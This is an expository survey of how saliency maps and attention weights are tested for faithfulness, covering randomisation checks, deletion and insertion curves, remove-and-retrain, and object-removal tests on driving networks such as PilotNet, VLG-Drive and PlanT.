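*FedXCrop* concludes that SmoothGrad partly fails because low-level image structure determines much of its map. The figures support only the narrower conclusion that the maps depend very little on the weights of the classifier that turns the features into a diagnosis. The maps do depend on other learned weights, since SmoothGrad's correlation collapses once blocks 14 to 17 are random.

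### Objections to the test

A map might stay the same for an innocent reason. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the digit is the only thing in the picture. A trained network should rely on it, and a random network will respond to it as well because nothing else is there. The two maps then agree, and the agreement reflects the task as much as the saliency method. In their causal reading, the task is a confounder, since it determines both what the trained network has learned and which images the experimenter tests. They therefore average over tasks:

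Λ(x) = Σₜ (S(x; Mₜ) − S(x; M′)) · Pr(T = t | X = x)

Here S is the saliency map of image x, Mₜ is a network trained on task t, and M′ is a random network. A saliency method that ignores the network gives zero on every task.

Yona and Greenfeld then designed tasks on which a trained network should differ from a random one. In the most realistic task, each image showed two small photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and the label depended only on the photograph from a designated group of classes. The fine-tuned network was about 77% accurate. Guided backpropagation highlighted only the espresso for this network but both photographs for a random one. Both guided backpropagation and the plain gradient passed on these tasks. The evidence is example maps judged by eye, a practice Adebayo and colleagues warned about, although here the experimenters knew which photograph determined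 the label.

Road scenes have the same confound. Lane markings are bright paint on dark asphalt, so they are among the strongest edges in the image and also the right thing to steer by. If a saliency map for a steering network with random weights highlighted the lane lines, that alone would not prove the saliency method ignores the weights.

A second objection concerns how the randomisation test scores methods. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found that it ranks saliency methods in almost the opposite order to an intervention. On three ImageNet classifiers, they replaced the 30 image patches that each method scored highest with blurred copies and measured how far the prediction fell. Guided backpropagation, the best-known method to fail the randomisation test, identified the influential patches much better than the gradient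 or integrated gradients.

Part of the explanation is that SSIM rewards noise. One of its factors is

(2σ_AB + C₂) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of the two maps in a window, σ_AB is their covariance and C₂ is a small constant. For two unrelated noise maps the covariance is zero, the factor is close to zero, and the method appears to be extremely sensitive to the weights. Gradients in deep ReLU networks behave much like noise, so they get a good score partly for that reason.

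Randomising the top of a network also leaves a lot in place. If the lower layers don't respond to a patch of grass, no layer above them can, and a faithful map will leave the grass dark before and after randomisation. Strong activations also tend to stay influential. Binder and colleagues prove a result for a single neuron with random, normally distributed weights. It implies that if one of two equally large groups of inputs is at least ten times as strong as the other, the weaker group has at most about a 3% chance of outweighing a positive contribution from the stronger one. Skip connections, which copy activations past a layer, preserve even more. *Reliable Explainability of Deep Learning Spatial-Spectral Classifiers for Improved Semantic Segmentation* (2025), which deals with driving scenes, adds that in a network with far more weights than it needs, some layers contribute so little that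 randomising them should change nothing.

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to fix the test. One variant randomises the network from the input upwards and averages the maps over 50 noisy copies of the image before comparing them. This made the gradient-based maps look less sensitive to the weights, as expected from Binder's argument. But the widest gap in SSIM between methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 on another, so noise explains at most a small part of the differences. A second variant randomises the whole network and measures how much the entropy of the map's scores rises, instead of comparing maps. The reasoning is that a random network should produce a less orderly map.

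These critics all accept the test's premise. Yona and Greenfeld agree that a saliency method that is independent of a network should not be used to debug it. Binder and colleagues would keep the test as a yes-or-no check for whether randomisation changes the map at all, but they reject using the size of the change to rank methods that pass. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) cites the test's shortcomings and still uses it as one diagnostic among others. Sarpong and Commey likewise call the checks necessary but not sufficient.

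### What the check implies for PilotNet's mask

For PilotNet, part of the result follows from the algorithm without an experiment. NVIDIA's mask multiplies the averaged activations of the five convolutional layers, and the steering comes from three fully connected layers on top of them. Writing A₁ to A₅ for the convolutional activations and θ for the weights of the fully connected layers:

mask(x) = h(A₁(x), …, A₅(x))

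steering(x) = g(A₅(x); θ)

The weights θ don't appear in the first line, so randomising all three steering layers leaves the mask identical on every image. If the eight trained layers were randomised one after another, starting from the output, the correlation with the original mask would be exactly 1 for the first three steps, although the steering would already be arbitrary.

The problem is clearer with θ set to zero. The network then returns 1/r = 0 for every image, so the car drives straight and no object has a removal effect. The mask still highlights the lane lines and the bottoms of the parked cars.

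Binder explains why a faithful map may change less than expected when the top layers are random. That explanation doesn't cover a network that ignores its input, because a faithful map of such a network would have to be blank. Grad-CAM also starts from convolutional feature maps, but it avoids the problem by weighting each feature map by a gradient that passes through the fully connected layers. PilotNet's mask gives all the feature maps in a layer equal weight.

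The mask still depends on training, because steering errors shaped the convolutional filters. A PilotNet trained on shuffled steering angles might well produce different masks, so the mask could pass the label test. The mask also changes when the cascade reaches the convolutional layers. The size of that change is harder to predict, because randomising the fifth layer replaces only one of five factors in the product. Adebayo and colleagues found that several saliency methods act like edge detectors on a single random convolutional layer, which suggests that even a fully random PilotNet could produce masks with visible lane lines.

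The mask shows where the convolutional layers respond strongly. Whether the car also steers by those regions depends on how selectively the fully connected layers use the convolutional features. Bojarski and colleagues note that end-to-end training leaves no hard boundary between the layers that extract features and the layers that steer.

The mask could still pass the shift test, because that test uses only the trained weights. In the trained PilotNet, the convolutional layers respond to lane lines and the steering layers use those responses, so moving the bright regions changes the steering. An edge detector might also have passed the shift test, though it can never pass the randomisation test. It would have marked the lane lines along with trees and shadows, and the shift test doesn't penalise a map for marking too much.

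The reverse also happens. Gradient saliency passes the randomisation test, but it misses the pedestrian in plain view of the invented car.

A map can pass both tests and still be worthless. Suppose a program seeds a random number generator with the network's weights and marks twenty random pixels. Changing any weight changes which pixels are marked, so the map passes the randomisation test. In the shift test, NVIDIA's padding at PilotNet's early input size would typically expand twenty scattered pixels to cover nearly the whole image. Moving the "salient objects" would then be almost the same as moving everything, leaving hardly any background to have an effect, so the map would pass this test too.

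### Checking a map against a planted mechanism

Most randomisation tests concern classifiers, though *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) extends both kinds to networks that locate objects. In *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception*, Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026) study whether a driving network uses the same evidence in a real scene and in its simulated copy. They checked their saliency maps differently, against a mechanism they had planted. One of their networks predicts a steering angle from a camera image.

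An optimiser adjusts the image's pixels for 80 steps to shift the predicted steering by 0.1, with penalties for large changes and rough images. Among the steps that achieve at least 80% of that shift, the method selects the one that altered the image least. The saliency map shows how much each pixel changed, so it is made from interventions and is not a gradient map. However, the altered image may not be a scene that a camera could record.

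Part of such a map may not depend on the network's weights. The optimiser's objective rewards smoothness in the altered image, so softening the edges in the original improves the objective score whatever the network has learned.

Safaei and colleagues constructed a case with a planted mechanism. Their measure, which compares the saliency maps of two images, detected the mechanism, but comparing the outputs did not. This is stronger evidence than a randomisation test can give, because it checks the maps against a known answer.

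### Editing the game instead of the image

Randomising a network's weights can show whether a saliency map depends on the network at all, but not whether a person's interpretation of the map is correct. Atrey and colleagues investigated such interpretations for agents that play Atari games. Like driving models, these agents use a convolutional network to turn images into actions, frame after frame.

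The study began with a survey of 11 papers, which contained 46 claims based on saliency maps. All 46 treated the bright areas as the agent's focus. Forty also offered an explanation for the agent's behaviour, but only three came with a further experiment. Several concerned the racing game Enduro. One claim was that the agent uses the colours of the dawn sky to prepare for the start of the next race, but nobody had tested this by changing the sky.

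To make such claims testable, Atrey and colleagues rewrote them in a fixed form: a set of things is salient, therefore the agent has learned a certain representation, which results in a certain behaviour. They then tested three claims by changing the state of the game in Toybox, a reimplementation of Atari games that lets an experimenter set the position of every object. The game draws the new image itself, so the picture has no grey patches or seams. For each edited state they computed three kinds of map:

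- Jacobian saliency, the gradient of the network's outputs with respect to the input frames.
- Perturbation saliency, the change in output when a small region is blurred.
- Object saliency, the change in output when a whole object is masked.

The first claim came from Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. Agents often open a tunnel through the wall, and saliency maps highlight it, so observers infer that the agent has learned to aim at tunnels. If so, a tunnel elsewhere in the wall should also be salient. When the experimenters moved the bricks sideways, the tunnel became less salient on the left and more salient on the right. To check whether this was because the paddle was on the right, they also moved the ball and paddle to the far left, but the original pattern did not return.

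This is evidence against the agent having a general skill of aiming at tunnels. It doesn't show that the map was unfaithful, because the map should change with the tunnel's location if the agent had learned to exploit tunnels only in certain places. Recording where the paddle went after each edit would have distinguished an unfaithful map from an agent with this narrower skill.

Atrey and colleagues did test the second claim behaviourally. In Amidar, a maze game in which the player has to avoid enemies, the displayed score was often as salient as the player's own figure, perhaps because the agent used the score to track its place in a memorised route. In separate tests, they reset the score to zero every few steps, replaced it with random numbers, froze it, and made it count down from 3,000. All four edits changed how much reward the agent collected over 1,000 steps, typically because it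 died early, but the score's saliency hardly changed.

The map and the intervention agree on whether the score matters to the agent, but the map did not show how much each edit would harm the agent's performance. For object saliency, the correlation between the change in saliency and the change in reward ranged from 0.04 for the frozen score to 0.27 for the resets, so saliency never accounted for more than 8% of the variance in reward. The paper's text describes all but one of these correlations as insignificant, but its table lists only the frozen score's correlation as insignificant. Even this weak relationship may be partly an artefact. When an agent died early, the experimenters set its saliency to zero and carried its last reward forward, so an early death changed both quantities.

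The third claim was that nearby enemies are salient because the agent has learned to watch for them. In 1,000 recorded frames, perturbation saliency rose slightly as enemies came closer, with correlations between saliency and distance of −0.19 to −0.32 across the five enemies. When the experimenters moved the enemies, the correlation was close to zero for three of the five, and only one enemy showed a statistically detectable effect, at −0.13. Object saliency showed no effect of distance for any of them. Something else that varies with distance during normal play, such as the enemy's place in the maze, probably produced most of the pattern in the recordings. As in Breakout, the experiment measured the saliency map rather than the agent's behavior, so it refutes the observers' reading of the map but leaves open whether the agent avoids enemies.

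Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are a tool for finding hypotheses, which must then be tested by experiment. *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development* (Im, Andreas and Zhou, 2023) gives another reason for caution. The study asked people with machine-learning experience to predict whether blurring part of a photograph would change a classifier's answer. Participants without saliency maps were right 57% of the time. Those with maps were right between 54% and 68% of the time, and no difference was statistically significant, even for an artificial map designed to reveal the answer. The study was too small to rule out a modest benefit.

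## Deletion and insertion curves on driving networks

NVIDIA's shift test treated everything above a brightness threshold alike. A finer test uses the saliency map's full ranking of pixels. It removes the highest-ranked pixels first, then the next highest, and tracks how the model's output changes. If the ranking is right, most of the change should come early in the removal.

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, turned this idea into two scores for image classifiers. For deletion, a program sets pixels to zero in batches, from highest-ranked to lowest, and records the probability of the original class after each batch. The score is the area under the curve of probability against the fraction of pixels removed. A low area is good because it means the probability fell quickly. For insertion, the program starts from a heavily blurred copy of the image and restores the real pixels in the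 same order, so a high area is good.

Neither score relies on human labels, so both meet Jacovi and Goldberg's condition for a test of faithfulness.

### A steering version of the curves

A steering network returns an angle, not a probability. An angle of 6° is no better or worse than 2°, and removing a region can turn the steering either way. The natural replacement for the probability is the distance from the original command:

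dₖ = |f(xₖ) − f(x₀)|

Here x₀ is the original image and xₖ is the image after k removal steps. With n equal steps, the area is

A = (1/n) · Σₖ (dₖ₋₁ + dₖ)/2, for k from 1 to n

A large area under the deletion curve is now good. For insertion, the distance starts high and should fall quickly, so a small area is good. *GNN-VIEW* (2026) makes the same change for networks that predict the state of the Earth system, plotting the absolute change in the prediction. For object detectors, *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* (2020) measures how similar the output for the partly covered image is to the original detection.

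A hypothetical network steers 6° to the left in one scene. The lane line contributes 5°, the kerb 2°, a parked car −1° and the sky nothing. Covering a region with grey removes its contribution, so an all-grey image gives 0°. Saliency map A ranks the regions lane line, kerb, car, sky, and map B ranks them sky, car, lane line, kerb.

| Regions removed | Steering, map A | Distance, map A | Steering, map B | Distance, map B |
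|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6° | 0° | 6° | 0° |
| 1 | 1° | 5° | 6° | 0° |
| 2 | −1° | 7° | 7° | 1° |
| 3 | 0° | 6° | 2° | 4° |
| 4 | 0° | 6° | 0° | 6° |

The deletion area is 5.25° for map A and 2° for map B. The average over all 24 possible orders is about 3.2°, so map B is worse than a random ranking. Insertion leads to the same conclusion, with areas of 1.25° for map A and 4.5° for map B.

Continuous outputs also cause a problem that classifiers mostly avoid. *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (Hama, Mase and Owen, 2022) points out that the curve may both rise and fall, and that the original input and the fully deleted one may give nearly the same output. On a straight road, for example, suppose the left lane line contributes 5° to the steering angle and the right one −5°, so the car drives straight, as it also would on a grey image. Removing one line changes the steering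 by 5°, but removing both leaves it unchanged. A map that correctly ranks both lines at the top would therefore get a deletion area of zero if the first batch of deleted pixels covered them both.

Hama and colleagues remove parts of the image in two orders, one meant to raise the output as fast as possible and one meant to lower it, and measure the area between the two curves. On the straight road, one order would remove the left line first and the other the right line. The method needs signed scores, so it can't use gradient saliency in its usual form.

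Deletion and insertion can also disagree when the network has a redundant cue. Suppose a network steers 6° if it can see at least one of two lane lines, and 0° otherwise. One map ranks both lines at the top, while another ranks one line first and the other last. Insertion can't distinguish these maps, because restoring a single line restores the full 6° in both cases. Deletion gives the first map a smaller area (0.75°) than the second (3.75°), because steering drops to 0° only once both lines are removed. Deletion also catches a dependence that masking one region at a time would miss, which was a possible flaw in Kim and Canny's causal filtering.

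Each point on a deletion curve is the result of an intervention on pixels, and the saliency map only sets the order of deletion. That order limits what the curve can establish. The first 5% of pixels may include half a pedestrian and a stretch of kerb, in which case the change in steering cannot be attributed to either one alone. The curve also does not depend on the sizes of the saliency scores, so any two maps that rank the pixels identically get the same area under the curve.

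### What to put in the hole

A deleted pixel needs a new value, and Sarpong and Commey caution that both curves depend on this choice. Petsiuk and colleagues used different fills for their two tests. They avoided a single-colour canvas for insertion because an oval patch on plain grey can look like a balloon to a classifier. They avoided blur for deletion because a good classifier can reconstruct a small blurred region from its surroundings and the faint detail that remains. In a road scene, a blurred lane line is still a pale streak that shows the lane's direction.

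Black fill doesn't change pixels that are already black. Hama and colleagues mention the general problem, that a baseline of one solid colour cannot give credit to pixels of that colour. On a driving network, black fill would make white lane markings look more influential than dark asphalt, and a black car at night would seem to have almost no influence.

Inpainting fills the hole with plausible road. Researchers have used a generative version to remove whole objects from camera images for the driving model Alpamayo 1. Inpainting produces the most natural image of the three methods, but what appears in the hole depends on the inpainting program. If the program continues a lane line across the gap, it restores the cue that the experimenter meant to remove.

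Replacing pixels with a flat colour or a blur also produces images unlike any in the training data. Li, Bai and colleagues (2020), in *Quantitative Evaluations on Saliency Methods*, call this a critical issue because the output can then change enormously even when the removed pixels had low relevance. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) prefers deletion to insertion for this reason. Deletion starts from the real image and stays close to it in the first steps, whereas insertion starts from an arbitrary baseline image. The paper also finds that spread-out maps do better on insertion and sharp ones do better on deletion, so the two scores can rank maps differently because of their shape alone.

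The fill can favour a saliency method as well as a region. RISE, the saliency method that Petsiuk and colleagues introduced along with the curves, works by covering random parts of the image. With N random masks Mᵢ, each between 0 (covered) and 1 (visible) at every pixel, the score of pixel λ is

S(λ) = (1 / (E[M] · N)) · Σᵢ f(x ⊙ Mᵢ) · Mᵢ(λ)

where E[M] is the average mask value and ⊙ multiplies the image by the mask pixel by pixel. A pixel scores highly if the class probability tends to be high when the pixel is visible. The masks darken pixels to zero, which is also how the deletion test removes them. RISE therefore measures in advance something close to what the test will score.

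RISE scored better than Grad-CAM on both curves. For the classifier ResNet-50 on ImageNet photographs, its deletion area was 0.108, compared with 0.123 for Grad-CAM (lower is better), and its insertion area was 0.727, compared with 0.677 (higher is better). Building a map by covering parts of the image doesn't guarantee a better score, though. A sliding window, which covers one square patch at a time, did worse than Grad-CAM on both curves, at 0.142 and 0.662.

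### Retraining on damaged images

If a network performs poorly on damaged images because it wasn't trained on any, one remedy is to train it on them. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, call this ROAR, for "remove and retrain". For each saliency method, they replaced the highest-ranked fraction of pixels in every training and test image with the average colour. They then trained a network from scratch and measured its accuracy. A larger drop in accuracy indicated a better saliency method.

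In their random control, ResNet-50 classified 76.68% of intact ImageNet photographs correctly. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels, the original network's accuracy dropped to 0.5%, but a network trained on such images still reached 63.53%. Much of the information therefore remained in the images, and most of the original drop came from their unfamiliarity. After retraining, removing the pixels that gradient saliency, integrated gradients or guided backpropagation ranked highest reduced accuracy less than removing random pixels.

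ROAR requires a lot of computation. Hooker and colleagues generated 540 altered data sets and trained five networks on each, or 2,700 training runs in all. A more serious problem for studying one particular driving model is that ROAR tests a different network from the one that produced the map. Suppose a network steers by lane lines and ignores the kerb. If the experimenter deletes the lane lines from every training image, the new network can learn to steer by the kerb and drive almost as well. A saliency map that correctly marked the lane lines would then get a poor score. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the evaluated model is not the explained one and that accuracy may not fall until every redundant input is gone.

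A map's shape can also improve its ROAR score. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, blurred saliency maps before running the test. Blurring a finished map cannot add information about the network, yet it improved the average ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons across three data sets, nine kinds of map and three removal levels. On ROAD, a variant designed to reduce such confounds, blurring improved the score in 78 of 81.

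Song and colleagues attribute this to blurring, which turns scattered pixels into solid patches. They removed half the pixels from each image in a collection of bird photographs, without using a network to choose them. A retrained classifier was still 71% accurate when the removed pixels were scattered at random, but only 28% when they formed one random rectangle. The shape of the removed regions may also have contributed to Hooker's ranking of methods. The two that clearly beat random removal, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, appeared to remove whole objects, while the others removed more scattered pixels.

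### Object masks against gradient maps on three driving networks

Mask shape matters in driving because an object is an obvious unit to remove, and covering its bounding box removes a solid rectangle. Zhang, Deguchi and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehensive Evaluation of End-to-End Driving Model Explanations for Autonomous Vehicles*, compared such masks with three gradient-based maps. They used 500 two-frame clips labelled with whether the car could accelerate, steer left or steer right, and trained three networks to predict these labels. Two process each frame with a convolutional network and pass the results to an LSTM, and the third applies convolutions across time as well as space.

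The object-level explanation masked the box around each vehicle, lane, pedestrian or traffic light and scored that object by how much the prediction changed. The pixel-level maps were Grad-CAM, integrated gradients and plain gradient saliency. To compare the two kinds fairly, Zhang, Deguchi and colleagues masked the same area for both. If the three most important objects covered 23% of the image, they compared masking those objects with masking the top 23% of pixels.

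They used the F1 score to compare the predictions before and after masking. The score is 1 when all the predicted labels stay the same. They took the area under the curve for masks covering 1% to 60% of the image, because all the objects together never covered more than about 60%. A lower value is better, and a network whose predictions never changed would score just under 60.

| Network | Object masking | Integrated gradients | Grad-CAM | Gradient saliency |
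|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRCN-18 (LSTM) | 30.94 | 32.01 | 41.10 | 44.27 |
| LRCN-50 (LSTM) | 40.01 | 42.18 | 47.30 | 46.37 |
| 3D-CNN | 33.41 | 38.97 | 38.64 | 39.37 |

Object masking ranked first on all three networks. Its lead over the best gradient-based map ranged from 1.07 points on LRCN-18 to 5.23 on the 3D-CNN. The order of the gradient-based maps varied by network. Integrated gradients beat Grad-CAM by 9 points on LRCN-18 but lost to it by a third of a point on the 3D-CNN.

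The object method's lead is weak evidence that objects are the right unit of explanation. Zhang, Deguchi and colleagues concede that their method scores objects the same way the fidelity test does, by masking them and measuring the change. The comparison matches the masked area but not its shape, since the object method removes solid boxes and the others can remove scattered pixels. It also includes no random ranking of objects or pixels to show how much damage the masks do by themselves.

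A better-controlled version would average each gradient map over the object boxes, as Atrey and colleagues did in Atari games, and then mask the same boxes in the order each map gives. Any remaining difference would come from the ranking. The F1 score is also a coarse measure for driving. If the network's estimate that the car can accelerate drops from 0.9 to 0.6, the predicted label and the score stay the same. Measuring steering angle or planned speed would reveal smaller effects.

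The study also asked five licensed drivers to rate the heat maps from 1 to 5. They preferred the object-level maps for every network, by at least half a point. By Jacovi and Goldberg's distinction, this is evidence of plausibility only. Zhang, Deguchi and colleagues suggest that drivers preferred these maps because masking a large object tends to change the prediction more, and large objects in the image are usually close to the car, where people also expect danger.

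Goldshmidt (2025), in *Attention, Please! PixelSHAP Reveals What Vision-Language Models Actually Focus On*, studied how the shape of an object mask affects the result. PixelSHAP explains models that answer questions about an image in words. It masks objects singly and in combinations, and compares the new answer with the original one. Each object's score is its Shapley value, the average change it causes when added to the various subsets of the other objects:

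φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

Here n is the number of objects, S runs over the sets of objects that exclude i, and v(S) is the similarity between the original answer and the answer when only the objects in S are visible. Averaging over subsets accounts for redundancy. If either of two cars is enough to produce an answer, each receives half the credit.

Goldshmidt works at Nexar and gives a car crash as an example, but the measurements use everyday photographs from the COCO dataset, and none involves a driving output. Goldshmidt compares three masks. The first follows the object's outline, which leaves a silhouette that the model may still recognise. The second is a full bounding box, which hides the object but also covers parts of its neighbours. The third is a bounding box that leaves the neighbours visible.

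For GPT-4o, the full-box mask changed the answer most, lowering similarity by 30.3, compared with 27.6 for the cut-back box and 24.8 for the outline. But it identified the object the question was about least often. Its top-scoring object was the right one 53% of the time, compared with 61% for the cut-back box and 58% for the outline. So the mask that disturbs the output most can be the least informative about which object matters, and a high deletion score partly reflects that disturbance.

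The reference in that test was the object GPT-4o selected as necessary to answer each question, so the test measures what a model should use more than what it does use. Choosing the most central object matched the reference 37% of the time, and choosing the largest matched it 23% of the time. Goldshmidt did not test Grad-CAM or any other gradient map.

### Replacing attended cells in VLG-Drive

A similar test can remove features inside the network, ranked by attention. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran one in *VLG-Drive* on a planner built from two pretrained networks, a vision-language model and a network that recovers the 3D layout of a scene. The planner combines their features in a 17-by-30 grid for each of three cameras, for a total of 1,530 cells. Three decoder layers then attend to these cells and output eight future positions, half a second apart.

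The researchers ranked the cells by attention and replaced the top 5%, about 77 cells, with the average cell feature from the same camera. They did this in every decoder layer and measured the mean distance between the old and new waypoints.

| Cells replaced | Mean waypoint shift |
|---|---|
| Top 5% by attention | 0.717 m |
| Random 5% | 0.066 m |
| Bottom 5% by attention | 0.0009 m |
| Cells along the reference path | 0.414 m |
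| Random cells, same number as along the path | 0.043 m |

The cells along the path made up 2.19% of the grid and received 12.89% of the attention.

Part of this agreement follows from how attention works. If cell j has attention weight αⱼ and its value vector changes by Δvⱼ, the layer's weighted sum changes by αⱼΔvⱼ. A cell with a weight near zero can hardly affect the sum, unless its replacement gets a larger weight than the original did. The shift of under a millimetre for the bottom 5% therefore follows almost directly from the arithmetic.

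Replacing the 5% of cells with the most attention in VLG-Drive shifted the path eleven times as much as replacing random cells. This is good evidence that the attention ranking picks out a group of cells that matter to this planner. If all the highly attended cells had been like the billboard in the invented model, replacing them would not have moved the path.

The researchers tested only twelve scenes, one for each combination of four route commands and three levels of planning error. They report averages without the spread between scenes. They also replaced the 77 cells together, so a dozen of them could have caused most of the shift. NVIDIA's shift test left the same uncertainty about precision.

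Going from cells to objects is harder. Each cell corresponds to a patch of 64 by 64 pixels, so a nearby lorry spans many cells and a distant pedestrian may occupy part of one. More importantly, a cell's features may describe more than its own patch. The vision-language features come from the last layer of a language model, by which point information from different patches has been mixed many times, and they also depend on the route command and the car's recent motion. The cell over the road ahead may contain information about a pedestrian waiting at the kerb. Replacing that cell would shift the path, and an attention map would highlight the road. Replacing the cells over the pedestrian would not remove any information about her that other cells contain.

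The features remain partly tied to their location. When Zhang, Zhu and colleagues shifted the vision-language grid sideways by one cell relative to the geometry grid, the planner's driving score on a standard benchmark fell from 88.27 to 85.74. This shows that position matters, but it doesn't measure how much information each cell contains about objects elsewhere.

The replacement feature is also ambiguous because it averages over a camera's cells, blending road, sky, buildings and cars. Putting it in place of a car therefore doesn't simulate an empty lane. The strong result for cells along the path could come entirely from the shape of the road, since a planner that followed the lane and ignored all other traffic might show the same pattern.

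An experimenter could test agreement at the level of objects by erasing one car from the camera images, rerunning both pretrained networks, and comparing the change in the path with the attention on the cells the car had occupied. This is much easier with planners that take a list of objects as input, and researchers have scored attention against the removal of whole objects in the PlanT family.

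## Attention weights against object removal in the PlanT planners

PlanT is a transformer that plans a car's path from a list of objects instead of camera images. In 2022 its developers reported that its attention weights reliably identify the most important vehicle in a scene. Four years later, Lusvarghi and Gozalvez deleted objects one at a time from the input of its successor, PlanT 2.0. When two objects affected the plan, attention typically identified about half of them, and roughly half or more of the objects it flagged had little or no effect. Much of the disagreement arises because the two studies judged importance differently.

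### Deleting an object from a list

In the original PlanT, each nearby vehicle enters the network as six numbers: its speed, two coordinates relative to the car, heading, width and length. A linear layer converts these into a vector, and the transformer accepts any number of vectors. An experimenter can therefore remove a vehicle by deleting its six numbers, without having to fill a gap in an image with grey or invented road. The shorter list still describes a scene the car could encounter.

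Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2025) updated the planner for harder traffic in *PlanT 2.0* and used it for controlled experiments of this kind. Their version also lists pedestrians, construction obstacles, emergency vehicles, stop signs and traffic lights, and has separate inputs for the road map, the route and the speed limit. They point out that equally controlled changes to camera images or laser scans take far more work, so systematic studies of bias in sensor-based models remain rare.

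Deletion is still an imperfect test of an object's influence, because PlanT 2.0 is sensitive to the order of its object list. Deleting the third object can move the fourth into third place, which may alter the plan slightly even if the third object was irrelevant. Gerstenecker and colleagues also include pedestrians in the list only while they are moving, and traffic lights only when they are red or yellow and apply to the car. A pedestrian waiting at the kerb is therefore not in the list and has no removal effect.

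### An expert driver that sees only one vehicle

Renz, Chitta and colleagues (2022), who developed PlanT, make the case for attention in *PlanT*. The transformer in the original PlanT combines information from all the objects into one summary vector, and a small recurrent network turns that vector into four future positions. Renz and colleagues scored each vehicle by summing the attention weights from the summary vector to that vehicle over all layers and heads.

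To check the scores, they used the rule-based expert program that had produced PlanT's training data. The expert predicts where every vehicle will go and brakes if it foresees a collision, and it can name the single vehicle that made it brake. The test has three steps:

1. Run the planner without carrying out its plan, and score every vehicle.
2. Hide all vehicles from the expert except the one with the highest score.
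3. Let the expert drive.

The result is the relative filtered driving score (RFDS):

RFDS = 100 · (driving score of the expert seeing one vehicle) / (driving score of the expert seeing all vehicles)

The driving score combines the share of the route completed with penalties for collisions and other infractions.

| How the visible vehicle was chosen | RFDS |
|---|---|
| Nearest to the car | 29.13 |
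| Largest removal effect on PlanCNN | 82.83 |
| Most attention in PlanT | 96.82 |

The expert drove almost as well when it could see only the vehicle PlanT attended to most as when it could see all of them. It drove much worse when it could see only the nearest vehicle, so the attention weights reflected more than distance. When the car was merging, PlanT attended to vehicles approaching from behind. In another scene, it attended to a slower vehicle farther away instead of two nearby ones that were pulling away. In some of the failures, PlanT attended most to a vehicle close behind the car and missed the relevant one.

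This is good evidence that PlanT's attention contains information that a driver can use, but PlanT doesn't drive in the test. Suppose someone replaced the recurrent network at the end of PlanT with one that always plans a straight line at constant speed. The attention weights are computed before that network runs, so they would stay the same, and so would the score of 96.82. But removing a vehicle would never change the plan. PilotNet's mask had the same limitation, since it left out the layers that compute the steering.

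A faithful explanation could also get a low score. If a planner braked for the wrong vehicle, an accurate explanation would show the expert that vehicle, and the expert would crash.

This makes the comparison with PlanCNN hard to interpret. PlanCNN is a convolutional planner that receives the same objects drawn as a picture. It has no attention weights, so Renz and colleagues removed one object at a time and ranked the objects by how far the planned positions moved. The 14-point gap could therefore come from the planners, the ranking methods, or both. Ranking objects by removal in PlanT too would have separated these effects, but the paper doesn't report that.

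The RFDS also doesn't penalize false alarms on their own. If the one visible vehicle is harmless, the expert foresees no collision and drives on, which is correct when nothing else is in the way. The score drops only when a dangerous vehicle is present and the attention weights select a different one. The RFDS therefore measures something close to recall, for one vehicle at a time.

Human labels are another reference for which objects matter. Gupta, Biswas and colleagues (2023), in *Object Importance Estimation using Counterfactual Reasoning for Intelligent Driving*, showed licensed drivers 409 short videos of simulated traffic. The drivers marked the vehicles and pedestrians they would watch out for if they had to take over the car. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez cite this study and the original PlanT paper as evidence that attention can accurately identify the objects that matter for safety.

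But such labels include objects that might become dangerous, whether or not the planner reacts to them. *Self-Supervised Relevance Modelling in Autonomous Driving via Counterfactual Analysis* (Lusvarghi, Gozalvez and Urbano Hidalgo, 2026) gives the example of a vehicle that stops before a junction to give way. The human labels would mark this vehicle as important, but adding one to an empty scene did not change the trajectory planned by Autoware, an open-source driving system.

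### Three attention scores for PlanT 2.0

Lusvarghi and Gozalvez used PlanT 2.0's own output as the reference. They generated more than 80,000 scenes in two towns of the CARLA driving simulator, with one or several lanes in each direction. In every scene, they deleted each object in turn and recomputed the plan. An object counts as relevant when its score R is above 1, meaning that deleting it changes the planned speed by more than 2.0 m/s or moves the path by more than 1.5 metres on average. These two thresholds are the noise floors for speed and path.

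The speed floor of 2.0 m/s corresponds to a small change in the plan. PlanT 2.0 plans four positions per second and takes its speed from the distance between the third and the fourth, so a change of half a metre in that distance reaches the floor. The path floor, an average shift of 1.5 metres, requires a larger change. The path has 20 points spaced a metre apart. If deleting a car makes the path jump to a lane 3.5 metres to the side, at least nine points must lie in the new lane for the average to exceed 1.5 metres, so a lane change that begins more than about 12 metres ahead doesn't count yet.

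PlanT 2.0 has a separate vector for each planned position and path point, and each of these vectors attends to the objects. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez combined the weights across the eight layers and eight heads in three ways:

- Last averages the heads of the last layer and ignores the other layers.
- Sum adds all 64 weights, as Renz and colleagues did for the original PlanT.
- Rollout multiplies the layers' attention matrices, to follow information that reaches the output through other objects.

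Attention rollout comes from *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (2020). Each layer of a transformer adds the attention mixture to the vector it received, so part of every vector passes through unchanged. Rollout represents this part with the identity matrix I. In the form given by *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026), each layer's head-averaged attention matrix A becomes

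Â = 0.5 · A + 0.5 · I

and rollout is the product of these matrices over all layers. Some versions leave out the factors of 0.5, which multiplies every score by the same constant and doesn't affect the ranking.

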